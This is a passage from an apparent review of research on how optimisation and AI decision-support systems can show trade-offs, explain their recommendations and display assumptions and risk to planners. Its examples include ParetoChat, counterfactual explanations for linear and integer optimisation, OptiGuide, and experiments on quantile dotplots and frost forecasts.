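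ParetoChat's user had far fewer plans to review, partly because the other methods can return several plans per request. When the user missed the best plan, the one chosen was usually close to it. On average, the final choice fell short of the best by 0.4% to 6.5% of the gap between the best and worst efficient plans. When the hidden formula gave diminishing returns to each objective, ParetoChat had the largest average shortfall of the three methods on every type of problem.

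In a further test with the simple formula, Ceyhan told the simulated decision-maker to make at least 15 requests. The number of runs that found the best plan rose from one to nine with three objectives and from five to seven with four. But the user then reviewed about 11 plans instead of six, which a busy dispatcher may not be willing to do. ParetoChat was also slower than the other methods. In the main tests with the simple formula, its sessions took three and a half to five minutes of computing, compared with 23 to 86 seconds for the others.

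No people took part in these tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro played both the user and the agents that interpreted the user's requests, and it may interpret its own phrasing more accurately than a dispatcher's. The results are therefore better evidence of how efficiently ParetoChat searches than of how well it interprets what people ask for.

### ParetoChat and the couriers

Ceyhan also tried ParetoChat on past data from the company's dispatch system, which assigns orders to couriers. Its three objectives are the total delay at pickup, the total delay at delivery and the total time couriers spend travelling to the pickup. For a city with 349 orders and 284 couriers, part of the session went like this:

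| Request | Pickup delay (min) | Delivery delay (min) | Travel to pickup (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A balanced plan | 0 | 166 | 340 |
| Minimise delivery delay | 0 | 144 | 381 |
| Minimise travel to pickup | 9 | 368 | 286 |
| Something between the last two | 0 | 177 | 329 |
| Something else around that one | 0 | 158 | 350 |

An operations manager can read the trade-offs from this table. The last plan adds 14 minutes of delivery delay and saves 31 minutes of travel compared with the plan that minimises delivery delay. Most managers would find that easier to judge than a weight of 0.4.

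The session for a second city, with 449 orders, went less well. The user asked for the smallest possible delivery delay, and ParetoChat used a weighted sum with 80% of the weight on delay, which gave a plan with 288 minutes of delay. The user asked for less, and for the minimum achievable, but ParetoChat kept the same weights and returned the same plan. When the user repeated the request, it raised the weight to 90%, and the delay fell to 285 minutes. ParetoChat made delivery delay the strict first priority only when the user named the lexicographic method, which is technical knowledge that ParetoChat should make unnecessary.

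The plan it then produced also had 285 minutes of delivery delay, but it was worse than the previous one because it had the same travel time and six more minutes of pickup delay. The LLM may not have caused this last problem, since the dispatch software does not guarantee the best plan for the settings it receives. For the same reason, 285 minutes may not have been the minimum. Ceyhan concludes that users need to see the settings and be able to correct them. A model newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025, might make fewer of these mistakes, but users would still need a way to notice the rest.

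A better translation of the planner's request would still not let them see plan B. The dispatch software accepts only weights and priorities, so when the user asks for something "between" two plans, ParetoChat averages their weights. If the delivery company's planner asked in plain English for something between A and C, an exact solver working this way could return only A or C, even though B fits the request.

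### Sales territories

*Tradeoff-Aware Territory Design* (Wang and Turiel, 2026) describes a system in regular use at the software company Databricks that helps planners decide which salesperson should look after which customer account. Planners want to cover the most valuable accounts, give salespeople similar opportunities, and avoid breaking up working relationships. These aims conflict because evening out the opportunities means moving accounts between salespeople.

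The researchers estimated the value of continuity by comparing accounts that had changed hands with similar accounts that had not. Customers bought less in the year after a handover, and the estimated drop was about three times as large for fast-growing accounts as for established ones. Handovers were not random, so some of the drop may have other causes. The estimate is still more useful to planners than a flat penalty for every move.

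The optimiser then produces several plans with different weights. In a test on past data, the plans compared like this:

| Scenario | Imbalance removed | Accounts moved, compared with the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| Much more weight on continuity | 34% | 46% fewer |
| More weight on continuity | 71% | 10% fewer |
| Chosen plan | 94% | – |
| More weight on balance | 95% | 10% more |
| Much more weight on balance | 95% | 19% more |

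This table makes the choice fairly easy. Going from the second row to the chosen plan removes another 23 points of imbalance for about 11% more moves, while the next step removes about one more point for another 10%. A planner who saw only the chosen plan would not know that adding more moves would reduce the imbalance very little. The table leaves out the value of the accounts covered, which is another of the system's objectives.

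Planners can edit the recommended plan, and later runs of the optimiser give weight to keeping their edits. In the test on past data, the optimiser's plan improved compliance with the planning rules by 78% over the manual plan. In actual use, the adopted plan improved compliance by 17% and balance by 7% over the previous plan. Wang and Turiel attribute the smaller gain to edits in which managers accepted lower compliance to make use of local knowledge that was not built into the optimiser. These are before-and-after comparisons, and the rules and accounts may also have changed between planning cycles. The comparisons also do not separate the effect of showing several scenarios from the effect of a better optimiser.

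### When there are many objectives

Two objectives, such as cost and lateness, fit on one graph. Seven objectives make 21 pairs, and a chart of any one pair hides the other five. With more objectives, fewer plans can also be ruled out as inefficient, because a plan that does worse on cost and lateness may still be best on something else. The three- and four-objective problems in Ceyhan's tests had thousands of efficient outcomes, too many for anyone to inspect.

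*From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) measured how people cope as the number of issues in a negotiation grows. In the experiment, 32 people negotiated a flat rental as the tenant, with GPT-4 as the landlord. They negotiated one, three, five or seven issues at a time, such as the rent, the deposit and the pet policy. Each issue had seven options, so three issues allowed 343 possible agreements and seven allowed 823,543. The tenant and the landlord each had a private table of points for every option, and some agreements gave the pair more points in total than an obvious compromise. On utilities, for example, the middle option was worth 120 points to the two sides together, while another was worth 135.

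Everyone completed all four negotiations first without help and then with a display. A grid highlighted in green the options that were good enough for the tenant and that the landlord seemed likely to accept. The software estimated the landlord's position from its offers, without access to the landlord's points. A bar showed how far the range of likely agreements had narrowed and which side it favoured, but the display did not tell people what to offer.

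Without the display, people's results held up from one issue to three and then fell sharply. The drop from three issues to five was 1.12 standard deviations, and the drop from five to seven was another 0.97. With the display, neither step produced a statistically significant fall, and the estimated drops were only 0.18 and 0.23. The display also brought agreements closer to the efficient set, where neither side could gain without the other losing:

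| Issues | Points closer to the efficient set with the display |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 5.50 |
| 5 | 8.94 |
| 7 | 12.4 |

The two sides' combined points also rose, so the tenants' gains did not come entirely at the landlord's expense. People also reported less mental effort. It is unclear whether the display saved time, because the paper reports shorter conversations in its results section but longer ones in its discussion.

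The main weakness is that people always negotiated without the display first, so they had already practised on four negotiations when they received it. The researchers chose this order because people who had used the display might carry its lessons into the unaided task. A second group that never received the display would have shown how much practice alone contributes. Every issue also carried equal weight, which is rare at work, and there was only one kind of opponent. The results support giving people help when there are more than about three issues, but the threshold could easily differ in a scheduling office. A scheduler also has to decide what each objective is worth, whereas these tenants were given the values in a table of points.

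When there are several objectives, planners can narrow the search by setting limits. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the user sets a desired value and a strict limit for each objective, looks at a few plans, and then changes one bound at a time. The researchers tested it on radiotherapy for cervical cancer, where planners want a high dose to the tumour and low doses to five healthy regions. Using records from three patients, an expert had 30 minutes to match the plans that doctors had approved. On a score where 1 means equal to the approved plan, the expert averaged 1.11 with this method and 0.80 to 0.82 when ranking or comparing plans. In one case, the new plan covered slightly more of the tumour than the approved one and gave the bladder a lower dose. The results are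 promising, but a test with one expert and three patients doesn't prove a clinical benefit.

The extra control takes effort. In a separate study, 21 online workers chose magazine covers by balancing only two objectives, realism and vivid colour. They found setting bounds more expressive than ranking or comparing images and trusted it more, but rated its mental effort at 3.75 out of 5, against 2.25 to 3.00 for the alternatives.

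Limits, like weights, can hide good plans. A planner who caps the cost at $111,000 will never see plan B, which costs $1,000 more and cuts lateness from 12% to 7%. Chen and colleagues therefore added a check that relaxes one limit slightly and looks for a large improvement in another objective. In the magazine study, people who had this check stopped searching sooner after a good option first appeared than people who didn't.

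## How can a system explain why it chose one plan over another?

Suppose the delivery company values one percentage point of lateness at $1,500. In thousands of dollars, plan A then scores 118 (its cost of 100 plus 12 × 1.5), plan B 122.5 and plan C 123. The system recommends A because it has the lowest score. A planner who expected B will want to know why. A system can compare A with B, work out what would have to change for B to win, or point to the past data behind the choice. It can also use a rule so simple that it needs little explanation.

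### Gains and losses

A contrastive explanation tells the planner why the system chose A rather than a named alternative. *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models* points out that comparing two plans is easy, but that in a complex problem the person asking may have no alternative in mind. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, developed a method that finds the alternatives automatically. They built it for Markov decision processes, which model a series of actions with uncertain results, but the same steps work for delivery plans:

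1. Choose one objective and set a limit that is somewhat better than the recommended plan's value.
2. Solve the problem again under that limit, with the original weights on the other objectives and a very small weight on the limited one.
3. Compare the new plan with the recommended one on every objective. If no plan does better on the chosen objective, report that the recommended plan already has the best possible value.
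4. Repeat for the next objective, and put the results into a sentence template.

No plan is cheaper than A, so the only alternative comes from requiring fewer late deliveries. With late deliveries limited to 11%, the solver returns plan B, which no weighted sum could select. The template would then produce an explanation like this: "Plan B would cut late deliveries from 12% to 7% but raise the cost from $100,000 to $112,000, and the improvement is not worth the extra cost."

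The template leaves out the number behind that conclusion. B costs an extra $2,400 for each point of lateness it removes, but under the company's weight, removing a point is worth only $1,500. A planner who knows both figures can argue that $1,500 is too low.

The limit in the first step also affects which alternatives the planner sees. At 6%, the solver would return C, and the planner would not see B. Sukkerd and colleagues warn that asking for a tiny improvement can produce a plan almost identical to the recommended one, which teaches the user little. Asking for a large improvement may rule out every plan, so they let the solver miss the target at a penalty. They leave the target and penalty for the system's builder to choose.

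Ninety-nine online workers took part in a test of the explanations, not counting seven excluded for invalid answers. A robot had to deliver a package in a building while limiting its travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. It was in half of the scenarios, but in the other half the robot had used different priorities. All participants saw the route on a map with its value for each of the three measures, and 50 also saw an explanation, which gave one to three alternatives with their gains and losses.

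The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high with the explanations (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). This does not mean that people were 3.8 times as likely to be right. For a typical participant and question, the paper's regression implies these chances of a correct answer:

| Robot's priorities | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
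| Different from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

The second row matters more in practice because it covers the cases where an operator should object. Without an explanation, people did slightly worse than chance, yet they were about as confident as when the priorities matched. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4.

The experiment could not separate the effect of the sentence from the effect of seeing the alternatives, because the control group had to imagine other routes from the map. A plain table of routes might have helped just as much. Participants had a price for every objective, so they could add up the cost of each alternative, which is harder for a planner who doesn't know what price to put on a late delivery.

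Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, had less success with a different design. They asked 100 people to rate explanations of robot routes on three maps. Adding a reason to a single move, such as "this leads to the shortest route", improved people's ratings of their own understanding. The fullest version gave reasons only for the critical moves, where the choice made a difference. It did not improve understanding as the researchers had expected, although people spent less time on it than on a plain list of every move. The explanations described the advantages of the chosen move but not its disadvantages, so the study provides little evidence about how to explain trade-offs.

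### The smallest change that would alter the plan

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the recommendation. Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, define three kinds. They start from a linear problem:

minimise *c*·*x*, subject to *Ax* ≥ *b* and *x* ≥ 0.

Here *x* is the plan, *c* contains the costs, and *A* and *b* describe the constraints. The person asking specifies which of these inputs may change and by how much, and which plans would be satisfactory. The software then looks for the closest set of inputs that meets one of three conditions:

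| Kind | Condition | Change in B's cost, if only that may change |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least one optimal plan is satisfactory | Falls by $4,500, so that B ties with A |
| Strong | Every optimal plan is satisfactory | Falls by more than $4,500, so that B wins outright |
| Relative | A satisfactory plan scores no more than a chosen multiple of the original optimum | Falls by $2,140, if B may score up to 2% more than A |

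A strong explanation may have no smallest change. In this case, any reduction above $4,500 works, even if it is only a cent more.

The answer also depends on which inputs may change. If only the price of lateness can change, B has no counterfactual explanation, because no price would make the system choose B. This would be useful for the planner to know before arguing for a higher price, because the company would have to stop using a weighted sum to get B.

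Kurtz and colleagues illustrate the three kinds of explanation with a model that the World Food Programme uses to choose the cheapest basket of food that meets people's nutritional needs. A supplier whose product is not in the basket may ask how far she must cut her price. If she acts on a weak explanation, her product may only tie with a rival's, and the solver may still choose the rival's. A strong explanation guarantees her the sale if the other inputs stay the same. A relative explanation gives her a price at which including her product would keep the total cost within an agreed margin, but the agency must still be willing to buy a basket that may not be the cheapest.

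She can act on the answer because she controls her price. In an example from *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, residents of a district without a health centre learn that it would have got one if its population had been 10% higher. This may help them check the decision, but it doesn't give them a way to change it.

These explanations can be hard to compute because every change in the inputs may change the optimal plan. The changes that work can also form separate regions, so the software cannot just improve a first answer step by step. Relative explanations avoid much of this difficulty because the satisfactory plan doesn't have to be optimal. Kurtz and colleagues found a way to compute them in about the time it takes to solve the original problem.

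Many operational decisions involve whole units, such as trucks or shifts, which makes explanations harder to find. Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* that finding a weak or strong explanation is then Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even when only one constraint may change. That is one level above NP-complete in the standard ranking of difficulty. Even checking a guessed change means solving another planning problem with whole units.

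One study tested exact methods on problems with 10 to 40 items, where the solver had to reach a required total weight at the lowest cost. The item weights and the required total could change by up to 5%. Out of 960 cases, the software found the best explanation in 668 and reported that 250 had none within the permitted range. The other 42 were still undecided after ten hours. Where an explanation existed, it changed the weights by only 0.25% on average. Few companies can estimate their inputs that accurately, so such an explanation can show a planner that a small error in the data would change the plan.

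The necessary change can also be in an unexpected place. In one small example, a city wants to keep traffic out of its centre, and drivers take the shortest route their fixed toll budget allows. The smallest effective change is to lower the toll on another road by one unit, which makes a shorter route around the centre affordable. The software found explanations for 22 of 44 larger networks, taking 15 seconds on average and 63 seconds at most.

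*Decision-Tree Surrogates* (October 2026) describes a faster approximate method. The software generates many altered versions of the inputs and solves each one twice, once normally and once requiring a satisfactory plan. If both plans have the same cost, that version is a weak counterfactual explanation. The software then trains a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no tests) to identify which regions of the input space contain such versions, and searches those regions for one closer to the original inputs.

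On 125 problems for which both methods found an explanation, the faster method took a median of 21 seconds, compared with 989 for the exact method. Its median change to the inputs was about 3% larger. In another 13 cases, only the exact method found an explanation, and in two only the faster one did. The faster method also found explanations for 82 of 100 problems about where to open facilities, each with 50 customers and up to 50 possible sites. Nobody has an exact method for these problems, so it's unclear how close those answers were to the smallest possible change.

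A planner may be willing to wait 21 seconds for an explanation, but the faster method cannot prove that no explanation exists. If the search fails, the software should report that it found no suitable change, not that none exists.

### Explanations from past data

The methods above change costs, limits and other parts of the optimisation model. An operator may find it easier to think about the circumstances of the decision, such as the season or the weather. *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (Forel, Parmentier and Vidal, 2023) explains decisions in terms of such circumstances.

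Their method applies to systems that base each decision on similar occasions in the past. Let *x* describe the current circumstances, and let *yᵢ* be what happened on past occasion *i*, such as the demand that week. A learned model gives that occasion a weight *wᵢ*(*x*), which is higher if its circumstances were similar. The system then chooses the decision *z* with the lowest weighted cost:

minimise Σᵢ *wᵢ*(*x*) *c*(*z*, *yᵢ*).

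To get an explanation, the operator names an alternative, such as the usual order. A relative explanation is the closest set of circumstances in which the alternative would cost no more than the recommended decision. An absolute explanation is the closest set in which the alternative would be optimal. (Relative explanations have a slightly different meaning here from the one Kurtz and colleagues use.)

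Suppose the clinic's system gives equal weight to the six most similar weeks. For an ordinary winter week, demand in those six weeks was 90, 98, 104, 110, 117 and 130. The critical ratio is 0.8, so the best order is the fifth-lowest, 117. For a school holiday, the six most similar weeks had demand of 70, 80, 88, 95, 100 and 112, so the best order is 100. If the nurse manager usually orders 100, the system can show her that her order would be right in a school holiday. She can then compare the two sets of weeks and decide whether this week belongs with the ordinary winter weeks.

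Forel and colleagues tested the method on an inventory problem with 20 products and a limited budget. They used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, with 50 to 200 past observations. Relative explanations took 0.28 to 0.48 seconds on average, and absolute ones took 1.65 to 4.41 seconds. When they replaced the random forest with a model that used the ten nearest past observations, an absolute explanation from 200 observations took about 24 seconds.

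The researchers also checked whether the explanations identified the right circumstances. For each alternative order, they knew a second set of circumstances in which that order was the best one. Absolute explanations pointed almost exactly towards that second set. Relative explanations pointed towards it less closely, but they tended to avoid irrelevant information that the researchers added to the data.

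Sometimes there is no explanation, because the alternative would have cost more on every past occasion. A manager who learns that her usual order would have cost more in every recorded week has good reason to reconsider it, unless something has changed that the records do not show.

### Rules simple enough to follow

The software in *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models* (Goerigk and Hartisch) prepares a few plans in advance, along with a short decision tree for choosing between them, instead of explaining each plan after a solver has found it. For example, a delivery company might use plan C in weeks with more than 5,000 parcels and plan A in other weeks. The software chooses the plans and the tree together to minimize the average cost over a set of past or simulated scenarios.

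They measured performance on a scale where 0% means using one fixed plan in every scenario and 100% means using the best possible plan for each. In simulated route-planning problems with four prepared routes, the simple rule scored about three percentage points lower on new scenarios than free choice among four routes. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because the researchers gave the other method only as much computing time as the rule needed. It also leaves out the loss from having only four routes, which can be larger.

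That loss matters more with real data. The researchers used 4,363 records of traffic speeds in Chicago, taken over 46 days on a network of 1,308 road segments. They prepared the routes and rules with half of the records and tested them on the other half:

| Information the rule could use | Two routes | Four routes |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic on any road segment | 12.1% | 17.6% |
| Only the day and the time of day | 1.8% | 2.7% |

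Even the best of these rules therefore missed more than 80% of the possible improvement. The rules easiest for a driver to remember, such as taking one route before 7 a.m. and another afterwards, were barely better than always taking the same route. These percentages are of the possible improvement, not of travel time, so the loss in minutes could still be small.

A company could reasonably accept such a loss where predictability matters more than a small saving, as it may for workers who want to know when they will have to work weekends. But a simple rule only lets people see which plan applies. They still can't see why the company prepared those plans, or how it balanced cost against lateness in preparing them.

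### Shadow prices and what-if questions

A planner can also learn about a trade-off by changing one input and seeing how the result changes. For a small change to a limit in a linear problem, the shadow price gives the effect without rerunning the solver. Suppose the delivery company meets a 7% limit on average lateness by alternating between A and C, at an average cost of $110,000. Tightening the limit to 6% means using C 60% of the time, which raises the average cost to $112,000. The shadow price is therefore $2,000 per point of lateness, which the planner can compare with what a point is worth to the company.

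If the company has to commit to one plan, there is no single price for tightening the limit by one point. It costs $12,000 when the limit is 12%, nothing when it is 8%, and $8,000 when it is 7%. A planner who used a shadow price of $2,000 per point would get all three wrong.

Shadow prices are part of sensitivity analysis, which studies the effect of changing the inputs. As Kurtz and colleagues explain, sensitivity analysis usually shows how far one input can change before the optimal plan changes. A counterfactual explanation can change several inputs at once and leads to an outcome someone has requested.

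For larger changes, the planner can ask a what-if question and run the solver again. This used to require someone who could edit the model. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (2023) introduced OptiGuide, which lets planners ask in ordinary language. A large language model turns the question into a change to the solver's input, the solver runs again, and the planner gets an answer based on the new result. Microsoft used OptiGuide for decisions about where to place servers in its Azure cloud business.

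*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes later work on the same approach. Developers build a large collection of example questions, each paired with the code that answers it. An operator could ask how much costs would rise if demand grew by 15%, or whether the company could still meet all demand after closing a factory. If the delivery company's planner asked for the cheapest plan with at most 8% of deliveries late, the answer would be plan B, which costs an extra $12,000.

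The survey *Large Language Models in Operations Research* (2025) puts OptiGuide's accuracy at over 90% in use at Azure. That figure is for a version built on GPT-4, and current models would probably do better. The remaining errors can still be hard to notice, because the solver may correctly answer the wrong question. If the language model interprets "8% late" as a limit on late parcels rather than late deliveries, the resulting plan may look reasonable. Showing the planner the exact change to the input would make such mistakes easier to catch, and would also help when the language model's wording doesn't match the solver's result.

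Kurtz and colleagues recommend using what-if questions alongside counterfactual explanations, partly because what-if answers are usually much easier to compute. But the planner has to know what to ask. To find out when B would win, the planner might try a saving of $3,000, find that A still wins, and then try $5,000, whereas a counterfactual search would return the $4,500 threshold directly.

### Why feature importance is not enough

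Many forecasting systems already give a different kind of explanation, a score for how much each input affected the forecast. One widely used method, SHAP, takes the difference between a forecast and the average forecast and divides it among the inputs. For the clinic, it might show that a flu outbreak raised the demand forecast by 15 units and a public holiday lowered it by 5.

These scores help the nurse manager check the forecast. If she knows that the outbreak has ended, she should expect lower demand. But the scores don't depend on the $2 cost of a leftover unit or the $8 cost of a missing one. If the clinic decided that a missing unit cost only $2, the best order would fall from 117 to 100, but every score would stay the same.

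An analyst could apply SHAP to the order instead of the forecast and include the two costs among the inputs. If the baseline were a clinic where both costs were $2, the scores would attribute 17 of the 117 units to the higher cost of shortage. That is an improvement, but the manager still wouldn't know that the 17 units reduce the expected shortage by about six units a week and increase the expected leftover stock by about 11. A contrastive explanation would state both effects when comparing an order of 117 with one of 100.

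### Which question each method answers

A planner who doubts the balance between cost and lateness needs to see gains and losses, while a supplier who wants to win an order needs to know what to change. A system may therefore need several of these methods. All of them take the model as given, so none can reveal an objective missing from the model.

| Method | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
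| Contrastive explanation | What would another plan gain and lose? | B has 5 points less lateness and costs $12,000 more |
| Counterfactual explanation | What is the smallest change that would make another plan win? | B would have to cost just over $4,500 less |
| Explanation from past data | In what circumstances would my usual decision be right? | An order of 100 would be best in a school holiday |
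| Simple rule | Which plan do we use when? | Plan C above 5,000 parcels a week, otherwise plan A |
| Shadow price | What does a slightly tighter limit cost? | $2,000 per point of lateness, if the company can alternate between A and C |
| What-if question | What happens if I change this input? | With at most 8% late, the cheapest plan is B |
| Feature importance | What moved the forecast? | The flu outbreak added 15 units |

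## How should assumptions and risk be shown beside a recommendation?

A screen has room for only a few of these answers, and an operator may have only a minute to read them, so the designer has to decide in advance what appears beside the recommendation. The four most important things to show are the assumptions behind the recommendation and the age of the data, the alternatives the system did not recommend, the range of possible outcomes, and the conditions under which the advice would change. Most experiments on such displays used students, online workers or office staff, so they are better evidence about how people read a screen than about how planners do their jobs.

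### Assumptions and the age of the data

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who asks an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The teacher checks the agent's steps against the aquarium's website, finds no mistake and buys the tickets. On the day, the aquarium demands a surcharge because the agent had wrongly assumed that every child lived in the state. The price was correct under that assumption, and the teacher had no reason to ask about residency.

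*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a Google DeepMind tool designed to show users such assumptions during the minutes they spend waiting for an agent to finish. A second model reads the agent's work as it progresses and lists the choices that the user's instructions left open. For an app that organises a shared meal, for example, the list might include the formula the agent chose for how many dishes to prepare. Clicking on that item shows the code for it.

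Sixteen people from a large technology company each completed one task with Sidecar and one without. Half made short promotional videos, and half built small web tools. Sidecar listed 54 choices that the agent had made unasked and 58 ideas to explore, and people opened 45 of these 112 items. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for considering alternatives they would not have thought of was 6 with Sidecar and 4 without. While the agent was still working, six people discovered choices they did not want. But the median rating for mental demand was also higher with Sidecar, at 5 compared with 2.5. The researchers did not measure whether Sidecar improved the finished videos and tools.

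Some of the extra effort came from items that users didn't want to think about. One designer without a coding background saw choices about an algorithm, which she was happy to leave to the agent, but she wanted to know where the spacing and fonts came from. Other users felt overloaded when suggestions ran more than a step ahead of their current task. A full list of assumptions would therefore be a poor display.

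A planning system should show an assumption beside its recommendation if the operator may know better and a plausible error would change the recommendation. The clinic's order of 117 units assumes that demand follows a bell curve, but dropping this assumption only changes the order to 115, so it doesn't need to appear beside the recommendation. The system should show whether it assumes that the records include patients who left empty-handed, because the nurse manager may know whether they do, and leaving them out cut the order to 102.

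The age of the data matters because every forecast assumes that nothing important has changed since the last record. If the system shows the date of that record, the operator can compare the forecast with recent events, but she can't tell from the date how much those events matter. The clinic's system could add that the best order stays about 17 units above average demand as long as demand remains as variable as before. If the nurse manager thinks that a new clinic nearby has taken ten units of weekly demand, she can then subtract ten from the recommended order and order 107.

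A system may also make assumptions about the operator. If the nurse manager keeps ordering more than the system recommends, software that learns from her overrides might infer that she gives more weight to avoiding shortages, but she may just expect more patients. Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026), in *Why This and Not That?*, studied this kind of ambiguity with a chatbot that helps people think through major life decisions. When someone dwelt on one kind of consideration, such as their feelings, the chatbot would normally have steered them towards another. The researchers made it pause to describe the pattern and ask why.

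In 232 such pauses with 62 people, 28% of the answers described a deliberate priority, 20% a personal tendency such as rationalising one's feelings, and 14% an emotion or need. People often gave quite different explanations for the same observed pattern. They may be wrong about their own motives, but the clinic manager has an easier question to answer, which is whether she disagrees with the forecast or with the $8 shortage cost. Her answer determines which number to correct.

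### The alternatives not taken

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at the University of Washington tested what happens when people see the paths an agent could have taken as well as the one it took. Their 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. Each worked on two questions, such as whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Reasonable analysts can reach different answers, depending on whom they exclude, what they adjust for and which statistical model they use. The results ranged from a negative effect to a positive one.

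Participants gave an estimate, looked at results that the researchers described as AI-generated, and gave a new estimate. For one question, they saw a single analysis, which was always the lowest or the highest of the nine available. For the other question, they saw either three analyses (the lowest, the median and the highest) or all nine. A grid showed which choices each analysis had made.

| Measure | Change when people saw several analyses | 95% interval |
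|---|---|---|
| Weight on an extreme result (0 = ignored, 1 = fully adopted) | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 |
| Review time | +138 seconds | 103 to 173 |
| Mental load from the task's complexity (nine-point scale) | +0.67 | 0.24 to 1.09 |
| Mental load from the display (nine-point scale) | +0.41 | 0.01 to 0.80 |
| Width of the range people considered plausible (share of the scale) | +0.02 | −0.02 to 0.05 |

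The first row corresponds to a standardised effect of −0.63, which is large for a change of display. Some of this effect is expected, because someone who sees results at both ends of the range has less reason to move towards either. The comparison was also with an extreme result, so the benefit would probably be smaller if the agent's single analysis were typical.

The last row is more troubling because people's beliefs moved towards the middle but they were hardly less certain, even though they had just learned that defensible analyses could disagree about the direction of the effect. Several tried to work out which analysis was correct, and one person chose the analysis closest to their own beliefs. A display that shows alternatives therefore still needs to show uncertainty directly.

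Few people came up with specific alternatives by themselves, which is a good reason to show alternatives on the screen rather than behind a "compare" button. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 people named a specific change to the analysis. Another ten said more vaguely that they would change the model or the factors it adjusted for.

Showing nine analyses had little benefit over showing three. People shown nine seemed to give slightly less weight to extreme results and to have a slightly higher mental load, but only 24 people saw each version, and the differences could easily be zero or in the opposite direction. Until larger studies exist, three is a sensible default if the options are far enough apart to show the nurse manager the trade-off, which orders of 116, 117 and 118 would not be.

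The extra review time is a serious objection in some jobs. A planner who checks 200 orders a day would need more than seven and a half extra hours if each took another 138 seconds. The clinic places only one order a week, so it would spend only about two more minutes. A system that issues many recommendations could show alternatives only where they matter, such as when another plan costs almost the same but carries a very different risk.

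The alternatives in this experiment all counted equally, but an optimiser has a score for every plan, so hiding its preference would withhold useful information. One participant wanted the AI's preferred analysis clearly marked, with the others visible in case of disagreement.

### The range of outcomes

An experiment on whether showing risk improves decisions needs a task in which one mistake is worse than the other. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) used a game about icy roads, and *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes three versions of it in detail. The player decides whether to salt a town's roads on each of 120 winter nights. Salting costs $1,000. Not salting costs nothing unless the temperature falls to freezing, which brings a $6,000 penalty. If *p* is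 the chance of freezing, not salting costs $6,000 × *p* on average, so salting is the better choice when *p* is above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%.

In the first version, 304 students saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some saw only that. Others also saw the chance of frost, either as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. A fourth group saw advice on whether to salt, which followed the 17% rule exactly. Half of the nights had much less accurate forecasts than the rest. For students who started with the more accurate ones, the results were:

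| What the forecast included | Average loss per night compared with the best policy | Salted when they should not have | Failed to salt when they should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 30% | 51% |
| Temperature and advice | $293 | 22% | 51% |
| Temperature and chance of frost (percentage) | $223 | 10% | 65% |
| Temperature and chance of frost (days in 100) | $205 | 21% | 54% |

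The last two columns cover only nights close to the threshold, when the chance of frost was between 10% and 23%.

Students who saw the chance of frost made better decisions overall and trusted the forecasts more. Students did not do significantly better with the advice than with the temperature alone, even though following the advice would have produced the best possible policy. Seeing the chance of frost also reduced the harm caused by inaccurate forecasts. But among students who saw the less accurate forecasts first, the type of forecast made no significant difference, perhaps because the early errors had already put them off the forecasts.

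The final column shows a weakness in displaying risk alone. When the chance of frost was only slightly above 17%, students who saw it as a percentage were more likely to risk not salting than students who saw only a temperature. Not salting on a night with a 20% chance of frost costs $1,200 on average, against $1,000 for the salt, but 20% sounds low. Students who said they had used a cut-off percentage set it at about 31% on average. Only two students mentioned comparing the cost of salt with the penalty.

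The form of the display also matters. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, asked 408 online workers to decide when to leave for a bus. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins per minute watching television at home and 14 per minute at brunch with friends, but lost 14 per minute waiting at the bus stop. Leaving too early meant a longer wait, while leaving too late meant missing the bus and part of the brunch. Each person used one type of display for 40 decisions and saw the result after each.

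The best display was a quantile dotplot, which shows a forecast as a small number of equally likely outcomes. With 50 dots along a line of arrival times, each dot stands for a 2% chance. If three dots are left of the eight-minute mark, someone who arrives after eight minutes has a 6% chance of missing the bus. By the last decision, people with this display had expected earnings of 97% of the maximum, five percentage points more than people who saw only the most likely arrival time. Their decisions were also more consistent, so the benefit extended beyond those who were already good at the task. A curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each minute worked nearly as well.

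A single sentence about risk was less dependable. Some people read a sentence giving the time after which the bus had a 60%, 85% or 99% chance of arriving. Those who saw the 60% and 99% versions did nearly as well as people with the better charts, but those who saw the 85% version learned little and did about as well as people with no information about uncertainty. The right level of risk depends on the costs, and a designer who picks one percentage in advance may not know them. With dots, people can count to find the chance for whichever time they are considering.

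People who used the better displays improved considerably with practice over 40 decisions, while those who saw only the most likely time barely improved. The whole session took about ten minutes, but the clinic's manager would need most of a year to see 40 weekly results. She might therefore benefit from practising on past weeks before using a dotplot for real orders.

### When the advice would change

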